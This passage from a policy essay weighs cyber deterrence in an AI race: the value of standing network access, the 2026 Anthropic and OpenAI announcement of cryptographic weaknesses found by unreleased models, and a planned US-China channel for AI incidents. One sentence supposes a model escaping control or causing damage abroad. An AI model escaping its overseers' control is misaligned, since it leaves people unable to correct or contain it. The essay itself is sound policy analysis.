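With these invented rates, the standing threat keeps its value when both sides improve equally, even though each access lasts 5 months on average instead of 20. The state also gives up less by revealing an access, because it would probably have lost it soon anyway. Threats might therefore become slightly more usable even if defenders improved as fast as attackers.

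But a state in that position would have to break in repeatedly, and defenders would catch it more often. Its rival would have to guess whether each intrusion was meant for spying, sabotage or maintaining a deterrent.

The counts of unrepaired flaws suggest that attackers have an advantage, but they cover software of every kind. The leading AI companies are unusual targets because they have unreleased models stronger than those most hackers can use, and they could use those models to secure their own code. A government-backed project would presumably get even more protection. If the security reviews are right, the companies do not yet have defences that would stop a state, despite their stronger models.

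If access to a rival's systems were easy to gain, Gartzke and Lindsay's argument would be considerably weaker. But the assurance dilemma would be worse, because a rival facing endless intrusions would have little reason to believe that they would stop if it gave in.

### Announcing a discovery without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of their discoveries. They had consulted the American government about what to disclose and when.

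This warning to defenders carried no demand, but it shows that an organisation can credibly announce a secret capability without revealing how it works. Both companies backed their words by bringing forward the replacement of their own encryption, an expensive step, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The American government confirmed the discoveries. Britain's cybersecurity agency did too, after the Americans had briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). A state could support a threat in a similar way, by showing its evidence to a third party that the rival trusts. Such a third party would be hard to find, since China has little reason to take Britain's word about an American weapon.

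Mathematical weaknesses in encryption also take a long time to fix. An engineer can often patch a software flaw in days, but an organisation with weak encryption has to replace it throughout its systems. Suppose an attack on all of a rival's vulnerable systems would be worth 80, and each month the rival replaces 5 per cent of the original total. The attack would still be worth 56 after six months and 32 after a year, so the sender could reveal a good deal before it lost its advantage. A way into a single data centre would usually disappear much faster.

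The announcement may also have had some value in the intelligence contest. The companies withheld the dates, so a foreign government that used the affected encryption would have to guess which of its old messages the Americans could read, and since when.

The discoveries were credible, but it was harder to tell what they meant. On 2 December the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day it and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people after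 a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse was coming.

These organisations all wanted the public to understand them and could talk freely to one another. A government warning a rival about sabotage would have neither advantage.

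### The channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have started to build a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, which might help. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two governments were discussing such a system, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

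Neither of the quoted announcements mentions sabotage. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the channel was still under development in November and was meant to cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. That sounds like a way to report a model that has escaped control or caused damage abroad. A sabotaged training run might also count, but no published wording settles this.

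The victim also might not want to report the attack, since using the channel to complain about a ruined training run would tell its main suspect that the attack had worked and how far the project had got. If China denied responsibility, American officials would have little reason to believe the denial, even if it was true. The channel would be more useful to a government that wanted to explain that a dangerous-looking event was its own accident.

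It could still become a place to discuss sabotage. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and they want the two governments to start talking regularly before a crisis forces them to. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal needs much more than regular talks, because each government would have to explain which kinds of AI research it would attack and which it would leave alone.
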